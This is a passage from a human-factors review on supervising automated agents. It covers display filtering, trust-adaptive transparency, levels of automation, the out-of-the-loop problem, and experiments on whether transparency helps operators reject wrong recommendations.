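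Filtering by exception shows the operator something only when it reaches a critical state. Archibald and colleagues let designers write rules that link a state to an action. In their example, a drone with a faulty engine lands and parks, and a rule then makes it send its coordinates to a human teammate. They used a model checker, a program that examines every state the agent can reach, to confirm that the drone always takes on the task of sending its coordinates once it registers that it has parked. But this is the only rule in the example, so if a sensor fails, the drone flies back to base and no rule draws anyone's attention to the fault. The check does not show whether the designers have thought of every state worth flagging. Exception rules can also miss slow changes. The autopilot on the China Airlines 747 kept the plane steady as the engine lost power, so an alert for a banking aircraft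 would have come very late.

Filtering by time available shows operators less when a decision is urgent. The National Academies suggest that explanations can help a decision directly when there is enough time to take them in. Vista ranked possible faults by the expected loss from delay in reviewing them. But operators could lose the reasons for a recommendation in an emergency, when accepting a bad one may do the most harm. If a broken sensor falsely indicates a failing engine, the filter might even hide the details that would reveal the sensor fault. Vista had some protection against this because its models included sensor failures among the possible faults.

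Filtering on request keeps detail off the screen until the operator asks for it. The detail remains available, and Vista's engineers could call up anything the system had. But operators have to suspect a problem before they know what to ask for, and looking takes time they may not have. Barber and colleagues warn that giving operators control over transparency may worsen miscalibrated trust, presumably because someone who trusts an agent too much sees no reason to check its reasoning. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) report an experiment that gave operators this control.

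The most ambitious filters estimate the operator's state. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes systems that estimate workload or fatigue from physiological signals and move tasks to a swarm of robots when the operator seems overloaded. The operator often can't see why the tasks moved, and models trained on neurotypical people may misread neurodivergent operators. A filter that used the same estimates could withhold a warning from someone who was only concentrating. Employers might also use the data for promotion decisions, which would give operators a reason to hide their fatigue.

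*Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (2026) proposes a gentler use of such estimates, in which software learns from simulated eye movements what to highlight for a particular operator. If real operators look at the screen differently from simulated ones, the software may highlight what they have already seen.

### An algorithm that adjusts transparency

*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) describes a filter that estimates the operator's trust and workload from ordinary behaviour. Participants searched 15 simulated buildings per mission, as fast as possible. Before each search, a robot surveyed the building and recommended light or heavy armour, and the participant chose which to wear. A search in light armour took 3 seconds, or 23 if there were gunmen inside, while a search in heavy armour always took 7.

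At low transparency, participants saw the recommendation and whether the robot had detected gunmen. Medium transparency added a bar showing how much danger the robot sensed. High transparency also added seven thermal images from inside the building.

The software can't observe trust or workload, so it treats each as a hidden state that is either low or high. It infers trust from whether the participant agrees with the robot, and workload from how long the decision takes. Akash and colleagues fitted the model to data from 196 people who had worked at all three levels online. In the fitted model, people with high trust agree with the robot about 98% of the time, and people with low trust disagree more than 99% of the time. Decisions take an average of 0.7 seconds at low workload and 3 seconds at high workload.

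Before each decision, the software predicts how likely each combination of trust and workload is, based on its previous estimate, the robot's recommendation, whether the robot was right last time, and the transparency level. After the decision, it raises the probability of the combinations that best explain what the participant did. Because trust and agreement are so closely linked, "high trust" here means little more than that the participant has just agreed with the robot.

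The reward function balances good decisions against quick ones:

$$R = \zeta R_T + (1-\zeta)R_W$$

$R_T$ is the expected time lost to the choice of armour, and $R_W$ is the expected time spent deciding. Both are counted as negative numbers. The weight $\zeta$ sets their relative importance. At 0.5, a second of either counts the same, and at 0.95, a second lost to the choice of armour counts 19 times as much as a second spent deciding.

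To choose a transparency level, the software calculates how much reward each level would bring, now and in later buildings, if it knew the participant's state exactly. It does this for every possible state, averages the results using its current probabilities, and picks the level with the highest average:

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau} \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,\tau)$$

Here $b(s)$ is the probability that the participant is in state $s$, and $Q(s,\tau)$ is the long-run reward for showing level $\tau$ in that state, given the robot's current recommendation and its last result. This shortcut, called Q-MDP, assumes that all uncertainty about the participant will vanish after the next step, so the software never picks a level just to learn more about them.

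With $\zeta$ at 0.5, the software never showed the thermal images, because they took too long to study. At 0.91 and 0.95, it showed them when it estimated a very high probability that trust was high, to keep people from following the robot when it was wrong. Reducing workload alone would not justify showing them.

Akash and colleagues compared the three settings with fixed levels of transparency in two further online studies, with 100 and 97 participants after exclusions. Fixed high transparency, which always showed the images, produced the best decisions but slow responses. Fixed low and medium transparency produced faster responses but worse decisions. The adaptive settings fell between fixed low and fixed high on both measures. At the 0.91 setting, participants made better decisions than at fixed medium transparency but took longer. Designers can therefore use the algorithm to choose a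 compromise between speed and accuracy, but it didn't beat the best fixed display on either measure.

The penalties also affect what the experiment can show about filtering. Gunmen were in half of the buildings, and the robot was right 70% of the time. Someone who followed its advice to wear light armour would lose $0.7 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 23 = 9$ seconds on average, but would lose only 7 in heavy armour. Heavy armour is also the better choice when the robot recommends it. A participant who knew these odds and saw only the recommendation should therefore have worn heavy armour every time. By Horvitz and Barry's test, the recommendation had no value. Participants didn't know the robot's failure rate, though, and many followed its recommendations. The thermal images could have changed the best action, and someone who read them perfectly would have lost only 5 seconds per building on average.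 But the images gave evidence about the building, not the robot's reasoning.

The model is also limited by its assumption that trust and workload don't affect each other. Akash and colleagues fitted it to people who saw one transparency level throughout a mission, although the adaptive versions sometimes switched levels quickly. Participants made every decision themselves rather than monitoring an agent through a long quiet period and then taking over, so the study can't show whether a filter keeps a supervisor engaged.

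### Layered and ecological displays

A layered display shows critical states first and makes more detail available to operators who want it. In Vista, each engine system had a fixed place on the screen. When the software detected a possible problem, that system's summary expanded into a fuller panel without changing the overall layout, so engineers knew where to look.

Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026), in *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, designed a layered display for a fighter pilot who supervises several drones. They sorted the properties of a mission plan into five levels, from its expected chance of success down to parts such as engines and hydraulics. The top three levels are always visible:

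- the plan's overall chance of success
- how well it meets the mission's objectives, and how risky it is
- icons for tasking, timing, use of resources and specific risks, such as the risk to the pilot's own aircraft

The icons are grey when there is no problem, yellow for a moderate problem and red for a serious one. The pilot can click on an icon to see the lower levels. In one scenario, an anti-aircraft missile system appears near the airfield that the drones are about to attack. The icons for tasking and for the risk to the drones turn red, and the planning software shows two new plans next to the current one for comparison.

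Airline and drone pilots had already tried earlier displays of this design in simulators. They identified abnormal states accurately and rated the displays as clear, but fighter pilots had not yet evaluated the new version. Its colours also depend on the planning software, so if the software has no information about the missiles, the icons will stay grey.

Ernst and colleagues describe their display as a blend of two approaches. A dark display shows only deviations from normal. Ecological interface design always shows information from every level, but arranges it so that operators can see how the values relate without having to work it out. In Norman's case of the leaking fuel tank, an ecological display could have shown the fuel leaving the tanks next to the fuel reaching the engines, and the leak would have appeared as a gap between them.

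Woods, Patterson and Roth propose a different remedy for overload in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* They argue that "organisation precedes selectivity", and that displays should show the relationships, events and contrasts that are informative in a particular line of work. A fuel reading may look irrelevant by itself but matter when compared with another reading, so a filter that judges each reading separately can discard both.

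### The failure nobody listed

The main objection to filtering is that a filter depends on its designers' guess about which failures will occur. In the drone illustration, suppose the aircraft has two altitude sensors and the designers believe a disagreement between the sensors will never matter. They set $p$ to zero, so the display omits the comparison however much a collision would cost. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000 and the collision would cost $200,000, showing the comparison is worth $20 on average and costs only $3 to read. The formula gave the wrong answer because the designers used the wrong probability, and they know least about the probabilities of rare failures.

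Defenders of filtering can correctly reply that every display leaves something out, because someone has to decide which sensors to install and where to put the readings. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve stuck open, and none of the many instruments in the control room directly showed the operators that it had. But a filter adds a second guess about what operators will need, and it can hide data that the system does collect.

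Highlighting is a more cautious option. Horvitz and Barry built a prototype that used colour to mark the readings most likely to affect a decision and left the others on the screen. An operator might still spot an unusual altitude reading, though the clutter would remain and the colours would draw attention away from it.

Ecological displays are a better answer, because they can reveal a broken relationship even when no designer foresaw the cause. The fuel gap would appear whether the cause was a cracked wing, an open valve or a bad gauge. Designers still have to choose the right relationships and supply independent measurements of each side. On the *Royal Majesty*, for example, a display could have shown the measured depth beside the charted depth at the ship's supposed position.

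Software could also allow for gaps in its own model. Horvitz and Barry wanted Vista to estimate how reliable its diagnoses were and when a person was likely to understand a problem better, but their paper left this to future work. A filter might, for example, show everything when none of its listed faults explains the readings well. This would help with an unlisted failure unless its readings resembled those of a listed fault.

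Debriefs are a slower remedy: engineers can compare the full record of a mission with what the operator saw and then change the filter. Until then, the only protection may be an experiment with failures that the filter's designers did not know about. If the experimenters choose only faults that the filter is already designed to show, it will score well no matter what else it hides.

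## The case for keeping the operator active in the task

Showing an agent's reasoning and filtering its display both leave the operator watching while the agent works. Some researchers think watching is itself the problem, because people come to understand a process by choosing actions, carrying them out and seeing what happens. They expect an operator who only watches to take over badly, even with an excellent display. They propose leaving the operator part of the work, including work the agent could do.

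Endsley and Kiris leaned toward keeping the operator active when they blamed passive processing for the loss of awareness in their navigation experiment. Kaber and Endsley cite earlier research in which people noticed changes in a process faster and more reliably when controlling it than when monitoring it. They accept that poor displays also cause accidents but, like Bainbridge, object to leaving the operator only the work the computer can't do.

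Supporters of this view still have to specify which work the operator should keep. Steering a vehicle, choosing its route and approving a route that an agent chose all give the operator something to do, but they may not prepare the operator equally well for a failure.

### Stages and degrees of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000 that automation can support four stages of a task. In a drone delivery operation, the stages might look like this:

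- acquiring information: the system detects a helicopter and highlights it on the traffic display
- analysing information: it works out that the helicopter will cross a delivery route in two minutes
- selecting an action: it recommends pausing departures
- implementing the action: it pauses them

Designers can automate each stage to a different level. *What to Automate* (2013) describes this level as the division of control between the person and the automation. At the third stage, for example, a system might offer the pilot several options, choose one and carry it out unless the pilot objects, or choose one with no input from the pilot.

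The degree of automation combines stages and levels, so it rises when the machine takes on a later stage or does more of the work within a stage. It only ranks systems, and it can't rank every pair. One system might do all the analysis but recommend nothing, while another does a little analysis and suggests an action, and neither is clearly more automated.

Under this scheme, a filter that selects what the operator sees adds automation at the first stage, while an explanation of the agent's reasoning does not change the division of work.

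### Ten ways to share one task

Kaber and Endsley divided a task into four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They assigned each function to the person, the computer or both, which gave ten levels of automation. The person and the computer shared monitoring at every level except the first and last.

| Level | Generates options | Selects | Implements |
|---|---|---|---|
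| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
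| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

The students in their experiment had to eliminate coloured boxes that moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and incurred penalties for letting them reach the centre. Nobody could eliminate every box, so the students needed a strategy. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation failed three times at random intervals, and the students had to work manually for a minute each time. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) appears to report the same experiment, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence.

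While the automation worked, the students dealt with the most boxes under action support and batch processing, where they made all the decisions and the computer helped carry them out. They dealt with fewer when they and the computer generated options together, which, according to the 1999 paper, was significantly worse than when either did so alone. Kaber and Endsley suspected that joint generation overloaded the operator, who perhaps had to think of options while also considering the computer's. But the penalty depends on the measure, since automated decision making, which includes joint generation, was one of the two levels where the fewest boxes reached the centre.

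After a failure, students recovered better if they had carried out actions themselves, one box at a time. They recovered worst after using batch processing or automated decision making, which let them queue boxes in advance. Kaber and Endsley think these students concentrated on future moves and ignored what was happening in front of them. This complicates the case against passivity, because students using batch processing were active and had made every decision themselves.

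The awareness results are just as hard to reconcile with the case for keeping the operator active. Students understood the state of the task better at the four levels where the computer selected the option or helped select it than at any other level, including manual control. Choosing for themselves may have left them less time to look at the boxes.

With automated decision making, operators therefore had some of the best understanding but made some of the worst recoveries. This counts against the idea that activity always builds awareness. It is also a problem for supporters of transparency, who expect operators with a better understanding to take over more effectively.

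The experiment took about forty minutes per student, and the failures came every few minutes. The experiment can't show what happens when skills fade over years, or when the first failure comes after months of reliable service.

### Eighteen experiments combined

Some researchers expect a trade-off between routine performance and recovery, in which more automation helps more while it works and hurts more when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a 2014 meta-analysis led by Onnasch that tested this on 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

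Few of the original papers reported the sizes of their effects, so the meta-analysis used rankings. Within each experiment, it ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by result, treating results as tied unless they differed significantly. It then measured how well the two rankings agreed with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 when the orders are opposite to 1 when they are the same. The averages were:

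| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after a return to manual control | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by the operator | 12 | −0.24 |

Operators with more automation did better in routine work, but they tended to know less about the situation and to perform worse after a breakdown. Their workload also tended to be lower, although this result fell just short of statistical significance.

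The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments that compared automation that only provides information with automation that also selects actions. In these experiments, tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a return to manual control. According to the meta-analysis, operators become far more vulnerable once the automation chooses for them, possibly because people better remember things they produce themselves. Its recommendation, where takeovers matter, is to keep operators involved in both choosing actions and carrying them out.

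That recommendation is plausible, but only two of the six experiments measured performance after a return to manual control, so the −0.90 depends on those two. The rankings also ignore the size of each effect, so an experiment in which more automation delayed operators by one second could count as much as one in which it delayed them by a minute.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that the evidence comes mostly from simple laboratory tasks. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Only one of the other four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured a return to manual control, and it found no effect of the degree of automation.

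Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that the levels describe real systems well. They quote a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration about airlines that gave their pilots a strict hierarchy of automation levels. Several later abandoned it because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight computer in many ways that don't fit a single ranking.

Laboratory experiments could also understate the trade-off. According to lecture slides on a NASA website, the harm is greatest at the first failure. Participants who have just seen the automation fail will probably watch for another failure, so an experiment with many failures may miss much of the harm.

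### The nuclear crews

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the trade-off among licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system manually or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. During the tests, a valve failed to close.

Jamieson and Skraaning found that crews' awareness scores rose with the degree of automation. They found no effect on how well crews handled the failure, nor the expected effect on workload. From the meta-analysis, one would expect crews with more automation to know less about the situation and handle the failure worse.

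Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, because the procedure system kept working when the valve failed, and a working system might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. They also objected to the awareness measure, which asked how important various plant parameters were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't compare gains in normal work with losses at failure. With only eight crews, it might also have missed a real difference. The crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, and Wickens and colleagues thought this deserved more weight.

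The objection about the valve is weaker in practice than in theory, because operators have to catch failures in the plant as well as in the automation. But a procedure system does not necessarily hide a failure the way the China Airlines autopilot did. The objections about the awareness measure and the number of crews are harder to answer. Knowing which parameters matter is a poor substitute for knowing their values, and a null result from eight crews does not rule out a substantial effect.

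In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to all five criticisms but remained sceptical, warning designers that there is little evidence for the trade-off in complex work. That warning seems fair, even if their experiment can't show that the trade-off is absent.

The procedure display may also have mattered. If it let the crews follow each step as the computer completed it, they might have stayed informed without doing the work. In that case, the results would be some evidence for transparency, but the experiment did not vary the display separately from the automation.

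### Keeping a task or taking it back

One way to keep operators active is to reserve part of the job for them. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with two degrees of automation in a simulated combat task. In the partly automated version, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot decided when to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in this version than under full automation, and they made fewer tracking errors than under manual control. Leaving one decision to the pilot therefore preserved some of the benefits of automation, though faster monitoring responses don't prove that the pilots could have taken over after a breakdown.

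The task left to the operator probably has to use the information they would need if the automation failed. Adaptive cruise control manages speed and distance, but the driver still has to watch the road to steer. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) points out that a driver in a highly automated car can attend to other things. Asking that driver to press a button every few minutes would keep them awake, but they could do it without looking at the traffic.

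Another way is to change the division of work over time. *What to Automate* attributes many of automation's harms to designers who fix its type and level in advance. Adaptive automation changes the type and level during the task, based on the situation, the operator's performance or estimates of the operator's state. It can take work from an overloaded operator or return it to one who has too little to do. A simpler version, periodic manual control, returns the task to the operator on a schedule.

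Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested both ideas in 1996. Their participants flew a simulated aircraft for three 30-minute sessions, tracking a target and managing fuel while automation handled the engine gauges. They also had to notice when the automation failed. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the gauges for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been missing too many failures did so. The comparison groups left the gauges to the automation throughout.

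All the groups detected few of the failures during the first 40 minutes with the automation. The two groups that then did ten minutes of manual work detected significantly more failures afterward than before, even though the automation was running the gauges again. The experiment doesn't show why the benefit outlasted the manual work. Doing the task by hand may have restored the participants' engagement, but it may also have reminded them what a faulty gauge looks like, which a good display or some practice could have done too.

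Handing work back to the operator has its own risks. Each handover requires the operator to take over part of the work, and an operator who loses track of who is responsible for a task may leave it undone. An adaptive system that returns work because the operator seems idle might do so just as an emergency begins.

### What each side concedes

Keeping operators active means giving up some of the benefits of automation. In the box experiment, more boxes reached the centre under manual control than under any form of automation, and automating the choice of options reduced workload. The 2014 meta-analysis found no threshold below which designers could add automation without increasing the risk when it fails, so even a moderate degree is a compromise.

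Whether the compromise is worthwhile depends on how often takeovers happen and how much they matter. Keeping the operator active pays when

$$q \times D > B$$

where $q$ is the chance that a job will need a takeover, $D$ is the average loss that an active operator would prevent in one, and $B$ is the benefit of extra automation on each job. Imagine that full automation saves $2 per drone delivery and that 1 delivery in 10,000 needs a takeover. If an active operator would prevent an average loss of $5,000, staying active is worth 50 cents per delivery, and the company should automate. If the loss would be $50,000, staying active is worth $5, and the operator should keep some of the work. As automation becomes more reliable, $q$ falls, so the case for activity weakens unless the remaining failures are much worse.

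Activity doesn't guarantee vigilance, either. Kaber and Endsley mention the 1987 Northwest Airlines crash at Detroit. The crew had not set the wing flaps and slats properly for take-off, and the automatic system that should have warned them didn't work. Pilots have plenty to do during a take-off, but this crew still relied on the warning system and failed to check the settings.

A transparency display can't keep an operator's skills in practice. Simulator training can partly do this while the agent runs the real task, so skill loss alone doesn't prove that operators must take an active part in that task.

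### An experiment to separate the two explanations

If poor feedback causes the out-of-the-loop problem, people who watch with a good enough display should take over as well as people who have been doing the work. If passivity causes it, the watchers should still do worse. Testing this requires four groups, so that the operator's role (active or watching) and the display (plain or transparent) vary independently.

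Each watcher could be paired with an active operator and follow the same run of the task on a transparent display that shows the reason for each decision. Everyone would first train to the same standard, so that a difference in skill isn't mistaken for a difference in engagement. After a long quiet period, one failure would occur without warning, and everyone would have to take over. The researchers would measure how soon people noticed the failure, whether they identified its cause and how well they controlled the process afterwards. The study would need many participants, because each can experience a first failure only once.

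If watchers with the transparent display performed as well as the active operators, feedback would be the better explanation. Passivity would be the better explanation if those watchers did worse than active operators who had only the plain display. Eye tracking would help to interpret the second result by showing whether watchers had read the display's explanation and still couldn't act on it, or had never looked at it.

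The experiment should include some failures that the transparent display reveals and some that it doesn't. If watchers take over well only when the display points to the fault, the display is working only as a good alarm.

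## Whether transparency helps operators reject wrong recommendations

Much of the evidence for transparency comes from a task simpler than a takeover. An agent proposes a plan for unmanned vehicles, and the operator either accepts it or chooses another. Because the researchers know which plan is better, they can count how many bad recommendations the operator accepts. This task has produced some of the strongest results in favour of transparency, although later experiments make them look weaker.

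### Two plans and eight missions

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had participants run missions with several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, an agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as its second choice. Every participant did eight missions at each of three transparency levels. In three of every eight, the recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Participants received such information before each mission, mixed with irrelevant messages.

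The simplest display showed only the plans. The next one added the agent's reasons, such as each vehicle's speed and coverage, in text and in a wheel-shaped chart. The fullest display also marked uncertainty by fading parts of the chart and the vehicle icons and adding notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, reviewed this experiment and several others for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. The percentages below come from that review, except those for the plainest display, which are calculated from the increases it reports. The last column combines the percentages into an average number of correct decisions.

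| Display | Good plans accepted | Bad plans rejected | Correct decisions in eight missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | about 76% | about 55% | 5.5 |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 6.4 |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 6.9 |

Participants who saw only the plans did barely better than someone who accepted every recommendation, who would have made five correct decisions in eight. Seeing the agent's reasons helped participants accept good plans and reject bad ones. When the display also showed uncertainty, they accepted good plans about as often but rejected significantly more bad ones. This is encouraging, because a display that merely made people suspicious would have led them to reject more good plans too.

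Participants took no longer to decide with the fuller displays, and their workload did not rise. They rated the two fuller displays as more usable than the plainest. With the fullest display, they trusted the agent's recommendations more than with the plainest, even though the agent was wrong three times in eight, and they also caught more of its mistakes. This fits the idea that people trust an agent more when it indicates its limits.

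The agent was unusually easy to doubt, though. It was right 62.5% of the time, and later researchers using a similar task cite evidence that people become more likely to rely on automation once its reliability passes about 70%. The information supporting each recommendation was also always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. Participants could therefore combine true facts about the vehicles with what they had read in the messages, like the convoy operator who hears by radio that the fog has lifted. The experiment did not test what happens when an agent gives false reasons for a bad plan, as it would if its fog sensor were faulty.

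### Separating predictions from uncertainty

Some of the same researchers later separated the two parts of SAT level 3, the agent's predictions and their uncertainty. In a 2016 experiment that Bhaskara describes, one display showed the plans and the agent's reasons, a second added predictions of how well each plan would succeed, and a third also added uncertainty. Participants accepted good plans most often with the third display and least often with the first, but the researchers didn't report whether these differences were statistically significant. Participants rated the display with predictions but no uncertainty as the most usable, and the one with uncertainty as the least.

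The group's other papers report similar findings. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) reports that performance improved with greater transparency, even though usability appeared to fall when the display showed uncertainty. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017) warn in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* that showing uncertainty might reduce trust as well as usability. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) found in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that adding uncertainty did not raise trust further. These papers share several authors and may share data, so counting them as independent findings would be a mistake.

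*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) later reported a fuller comparison, in which participants defended a base with a team of different vehicles. The displays resembled Mercado's, with one showing basic information, another adding reasons, and a third adding uncertainty as well. With more transparency, participants performed better and calibrated their trust better, and they did not report significantly more workload. But they also took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read. The researchers consider the delay minor, which may be reasonable when operators are planning a patrol but not when they have to stop an intruder.

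The improvement in accuracy therefore appeared more than once, but it sometimes had drawbacks. Bhaskara suspects that too much information can overwhelm people, and cites an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues with the infantry squad robot. Participants best understood the robot's reasoning and its expected outcomes when they saw its predictions. When the display also showed uncertainty information, their scores were no longer significantly better than with the simpler displays. This is weak evidence of overload, because those scores weren't significantly worse than with the predictions alone.

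### A hundred missions at each level

Researchers in Australia have run a longer series of experiments on choosing vehicles, with less encouraging results for rejecting wrong advice. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) reports one in which participants could check the advice with a calculator, at a price, and some decisions had more money at stake than others. When the stakes were higher, participants checked more often and rejected more of the wrong advice. With greater transparency, their decisions were no more accurate, but they checked less and no longer took extra time over the risky decisions.

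Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit. It would be one if the display gave participants the same information as the calculator would have. But participants may also have checked less because a plausible explanation reassured them, and an easily reassured operator may not notice when the explanation is wrong.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) shows most clearly how people use the extra information. In the study, 131 students completed 200 missions, 100 with each of two displays. An aid recommended one of two vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle, allowing for route conditions such as rain. The aid was right 75% of the time, and participants had 25 seconds to accept its recommendation or choose the other vehicle.

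The low-transparency display showed how heavily the aid weighted each factor. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle the aid rated higher on each factor, which conditions it had accounted for, and the scores it had calculated. This display made the aid's mistakes visible. If the aid had not accounted for rain, for example, its chart had no rain symbol, and a participant could catch the error by comparing the chart with the map.

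Half the participants also saw how confident the aid was. For the other half, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report these averages:

| Measure | Low transparency | High transparency | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations accepted | 85% | 91% | 0.70 |
| Bad recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% | no significant effect |
| Sensitivity | 1.79 | 2.18 | 0.39 |
| Bias (negative = inclined to agree) | −0.23 | −0.40 | 0.63 |
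| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s | 0.42 |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 0.16 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 0.34 |

The effect size *d* is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

On these figures, transparency helped on almost every measure except the rejection of bad recommendations. In a hundred missions with 25 bad recommendations, a typical participant accepted about seven of them with either display.

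Sensitivity can rise without any improvement in rejection because it measures how well people tell good recommendations from bad, while bias measures how readily they agree. The formulas are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $d'$ is sensitivity, $c$ is bias, $H$ is the share of good recommendations accepted and $F$ is the share of bad ones accepted. The function $z$ converts each share to a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Participants became better at telling good recommendations from bad ones but also more inclined to agree, so nearly all of the improvement was in accepting good recommendations. The group averages imply that if their bias had stayed the same, they would have accepted about 89% of the good recommendations and rejected about 77% of the bad ones.

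That would have given slightly fewer correct decisions overall, since good recommendations were three times as common as bad ones. Agreeing more was therefore a reasonable strategy for students earning a performance bonus. It would be a poor strategy where accepting a bad plan does far more harm than rejecting a good one, such as when the bad plan sends a vehicle into a minefield.

In 20 practice missions before the main task, the students chose vehicles without the aid and got about 83% right. When the aid recommended the wrong vehicle in the main task, they chose the right one only about 73% of the time, even with the fuller display. The practice missions may have been easier, but the wrong recommendations seem to have led some students to choices they would not have made alone, and seeing the aid's reasoning did not prevent this.

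### Reliability, time pressure and newer results

The same pattern appeared when Gegoff and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, compared medium and high transparency with aids of lower and higher reliability. Participants accepted 94% of good recommendations at high transparency and 88% at medium, a nearly large effect by the usual conventions (partial eta squared of 0.13, where 0.14 counts as large). At medium transparency, they accepted far fewer good recommendations from the less reliable aid than from the more reliable one (*d* = 1.06). High transparency removed this difference.

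Transparency had no overall effect on how often participants rejected bad recommendations. Among participants with high transparency, those using the more reliable aid rejected fewer of its bad recommendations than those using the less reliable one (*d* = 0.43). Gegoff and colleagues suspected that people didn't study the explanation closely when they thought the aid was reliable. If so, transparency becomes less useful for catching an agent's errors as operators trust the agent more.

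Tatasciore and Loft examined the same kind of task under time pressure in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, and a 2023 experiment gave participants a second task to do at the same time. In both, greater transparency made participants better at telling good recommendations from bad, mostly because they accepted more of the good ones, but it also made them more inclined to agree with recommendations overall. But Bhaskara and colleagues reported in 2021 that participants with greater transparency rejected fewer bad recommendations and became worse at telling good ones from bad.

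High transparency does not reliably improve even overall accuracy. When Tatasciore and colleagues tested operator-selected transparency in 2025, they also compared fixed low and high levels, and found that high transparency made decisions faster but no more accurate. Their first experiment had 73 participants, enough for a 95% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.43, the size they expected from their earlier work. High transparency still has an advantage when their experiments are pooled, but the 2025 result suggests that the advantage is smaller, or depends more on the details of the task, than the earlier results implied.

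In one experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) told participants in a simplified ship-collision task which information an imperfect aid used to make its recommendations. Participants told this beforehand followed the aid more and performed better. Here too, transparency improved performance by increasing agreement with the aid, which helps only if the aid is usually right.

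Mercado's participants rejected more bad plans with greater transparency, while most of the Australian participants did not, perhaps because the agents failed in different ways. Mercado's agent gave accurate reasons but lacked a fact the operator had. The aid in the 2024 experiment displayed its own mistaken calculations, sometimes with a green border around the wrong vehicle's score. The clue to the error was on the screen, but it was often a missing symbol, which is much harder to notice than a reason that contradicts a message from the commander. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so only an experiment that varied the kind of error could confirm this explanation.

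### Uncertainty and confidence

Mercado's participants rejected bad plans most often when the display showed uncertainty, but the Australian results suggest that the benefit depends on the kind of uncertainty shown. In the 2024 experiment, half of the participants also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. The researchers explained that these meant 60% and 90% confident, and the aid was right at those rates.

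Showing participants the aid's confidence made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload, trust or usability, even though they clearly used the information. They rejected 74% of bad recommendations when the aid was somewhat confident, but only 64% when it was highly confident. They also accepted fewer good recommendations when its confidence was lower. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and participants still accepted about seven bad recommendations per hundred missions.

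Participants could not have known from the aid's confidence alone which recommendations to reject. Even a "somewhat confident" recommendation was right 60% of the time, so someone with no other information should have accepted it. Confidence could, however, help participants decide when to check the aid's work more carefully. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft had hoped that low confidence would make people study the fuller display and catch more mistakes, but they found no evidence that it did.

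They contrast this with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which an aid advised pilots about ice on the aircraft. The aid's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting it without checking anything. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence were less likely to follow bad advice than those who only knew its overall reliability. But some rejected all the low-confidence advice, including the quarter that was right.

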